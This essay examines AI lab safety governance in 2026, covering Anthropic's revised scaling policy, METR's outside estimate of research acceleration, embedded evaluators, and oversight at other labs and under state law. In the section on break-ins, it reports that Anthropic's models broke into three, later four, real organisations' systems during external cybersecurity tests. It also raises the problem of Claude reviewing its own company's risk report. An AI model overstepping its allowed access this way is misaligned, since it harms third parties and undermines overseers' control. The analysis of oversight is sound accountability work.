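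On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Under the new version, it would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports with outside review.

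The change depends on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what competitors have already created. Suppose the models on sale create a 3% chance of a catastrophe, and a new one would raise it to 3.2%. The overall risk is then 3.2%, and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. If five companies each release such a model in turn, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.2 points, while the total rises from 3% to 4%. The five bank desks that each hold a reasonable amount of the same risk create the same problem, but nobody is in charge of adding up the risk across the five AI companies.

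The rewrite can be read as Anthropic raising a limit once it began to constrain the company. The dates support this reading, because on 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Competition was also one of Lehman's reasons for raising its risk limit. Anthropic had loosened a rule before, in 2024, when it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. It disclosed this itself, and argued that rushing made the tests worse.

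The other reading is that no company could have kept the rule alone. If Anthropic had stopped in the example above, the risk would have been 3% instead of 3.2%, and the remaining developers would have been the ones who cared less about the risk. Anthropic blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of federal regulation. It had hoped its policy would spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did write frameworks, and two states put the idea into law, but there was no agreement on how dangerous particular models were. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start.

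In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his other post on the rewrite, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but he still thinks it broke promises that other people had relied on. Both points seem right. Karnofsky's argument would have been just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and could have said that it depended on competitors. A company should expect suspicion if it finds the flaw in a rule only when the rule is about to constrain it.

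Anthropic replaced the rule with something better than Lehman had. The research group GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust have to approve any decision that rests partly on marginal risk. The hard limit can now be overridden with their approval, so the safeguard will work only if the directors and trustees are willing to refuse.

### An outside estimate of a threshold

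The threshold for automated research came up again in the autumn. Under Anthropic's policy, AI meets it by doubling the rate of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

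The comparison is inexact because METR and the policy use different starting periods. If progress was already faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the years before, doubling that pace would exceed the policy's threshold. But the low end of METR's range is well below a doubling.

METR also checked Anthropic's own account by reading a public and a private version of the company's August risk report. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the most serious finding about Anthropic so far, because outsiders rely on the public report to judge whether a limit has been reached. It does not show that anyone meant to mislead. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put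 it together.

The public cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says so at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and lists what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

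That argument is reasonable, but it would also suit a company with something to hide. METR saw the material before Anthropic redacted it, which is some protection. METR had less trouble with redactions in an earlier assessment of AI agents inside four companies, in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions.

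McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary written by an AI system. If that is right, Anthropic responded to the evidence as it had promised. A director would still want to know which part it activated and whether it did so before or after METR published.

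Control of the measurement raises a question at Anthropic that did not arise at banks, because the company's own models do some of the judging. Anthropic has said that ruling out this threshold takes more subjective judgement than it would like. Claude, its family of models, now performs safety audits and writes most of the company's code, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times, *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on whether the models might act against the company's wishes includes a review by Claude. This review may well catch mistakes, but it should not count as a second line of defence.

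### Break-ins, resignations and a pause

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, starting in April, during cybersecurity tests run by an external partner. It later reported a fourth case. Up to three months passed between the first break-in and the disclosure, so either the safety staff did not know or the company waited. A director can find out which by asking for the date of the first internal message about the first break-in.

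Anthropic then halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pause that August, these steps followed a public embarrassment, so they are weak evidence of what the safety staff could have stopped beforehand.

Two researchers resigned publicly that year. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, left in February. In an open letter, he warned that the world was in danger from several connected crises and said he had repeatedly seen, at Anthropic and elsewhere, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not name any decision he thought the company had got wrong.

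When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

Neither resignation shows that Anthropic punishes people who object. Coxon's complaint clearly reached the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has the power to decide and who responded with an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. But Coxon had to leave before that happened. We would learn more from knowing whether he had said the same thing inside the company, to whom, and what they did about it. Anthropic widened its internal channels for reporting breaches of the policy in February and has a written rule against retaliation. Those are formal protections,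 and HBOS's treatment of Moore is a reason to look for named people who have used such channels and stayed.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

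This is better evidence than the summer pause, because Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Moving senior people off model-building is also expensive and hard to fake. But the company was under outside pressure. Over 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day it listed, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. The shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so shareholders did not penalise the company for the decision.

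An outsider also can't tell who asked for the delay. If Amodei wanted it, the Responsible Scaling Officer did not have to use any power. The harder case is when the officer wants to wait and Amodei doesn't.

One of the new rules may eventually provide such a case. Under it, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help research the next one. Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so the company's wait is at most about a quarter of what he thinks may be necessary. To learn how the safety staff are faring, one could ask whether they wanted a longer wait.

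### Six outsiders with staff laptops

In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR. Six people got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

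METR can publish without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. METR may describe what was removed and say whether it agrees. These terms look better than OpenAI's for judging a safety function, because Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. But an assessor would need to cite details of how models are built, which Anthropic may remove, to prove that a risk report was wrong.

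Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened the company's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and their processes have been examined for decades.

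A hypothetical example supports him. Suppose a company makes 50 important safety decisions in a year and wrongly overrides its staff in three. Assessors who examine ten decisions at random will miss all three about half the time. Asking employees which decisions they objected to would work better, so access to staff matters more than access to files. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

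Independence varies among the evaluators too. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access to their models. Accenture, a consulting firm, also evaluates Anthropic, and the two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money. But Anthropic itself says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, and when HBOS had its own auditor investigate Moore's dismissal, people doubted the result even though the work was thorough.

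### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

An outsider can most easily compare the other three companies by the outside checks they have accepted.

| Check | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of AI agents inside companies, early 2026 | Took part | Took part | Took part | Not among the participants |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed | Declined | Signed the safety chapter only |
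| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The first row is the strongest evidence, because participants had to give outside testers access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. But taking part doesn't show whether a company listens to its own safety staff. The pilot was voluntary and had only four participants, so xAI's absence is weak evidence either way.

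The six questions also need adjusting to who is in charge. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so an objection to a model might have to pass through two sets of executives before it reached a director. In 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal bodies, a Responsibility and Safety Council and a council on advanced AI led by its co-founder Shane Legg. Legg was also its chief AGI scientist, so Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, put a senior researcher in a position to judge research. An outsider should ask whether either body can hold back a launch that Google's product executives want, and who can overrule it. Credit Suisse's UK staff saw the risk from Archegos and treated it as New York's problem, and a subsidiary's safety council could easily treat the risks of its parent's launches as the parent's problem.

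Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls a majority of its shareholder votes. A safety officer who took a disagreement to the board would be appealing to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace. Formal access to the board therefore gives a safety officer less independence at Meta than at a company with no controlling shareholder. It is more useful to ask whether Zuckerberg has changed a decision after hearing an objection. Elon Musk's control of xAI creates the same difficulty.

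At all three companies, a delay that the company attributes to safety should count as evidence only if someone can show what the safety staff recommended, and a departure only if the person who left had objected to something. A company director could find both in a year of launch papers and a list of people who left. Journalists would have to find those people and ask them.

### State laws, auditors and the White House accord

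The law provides some of the checks that could expose a sidelined safety function. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects employees whose job is to assess the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager. Antoncic and Roseman raised their objections with managers, so a rule like this would come closer to covering them than the EU's code does. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, which gives objectors a route to the board that doesn't run through the chief executive. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

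Illinois has gone further towards audits. Auditors would detect a sidelined function only if they compared the draft risk assessments with the final ones and spoke to the people who wrote them. If they checked only that a company had followed its written procedure, they could pass one that ignores its safety staff, as the SEC did with Lehman. A director or journalist reading an audit report should first check what the auditors were allowed to see.

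The Korea Times article suggests another route through the securities laws. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of US public companies must assess their controls over financial reporting, and at many of these companies an independent auditor must verify the assessment. A similar rule for AI safety would require executives to state, for example, that safety staff can delay a launch, and require someone to test the claim. It could apply to Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, which are all publicly traded. Executives would have a reason to be careful that they don't have under a voluntary framework, because untrue statements to investors can lead to lawsuits.

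The White House accord covers all four companies, along with OpenAI and Nvidia. Its signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. The auditor could matter more than the committee, because US banks that had to create risk committees did not become measurably safer. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor unless someone else is given the job. Anthropic has already agreed to let its Trust approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. The other signatories could do the same for their auditors without waiting for a law, by giving the choice to directors who have no part in launches.
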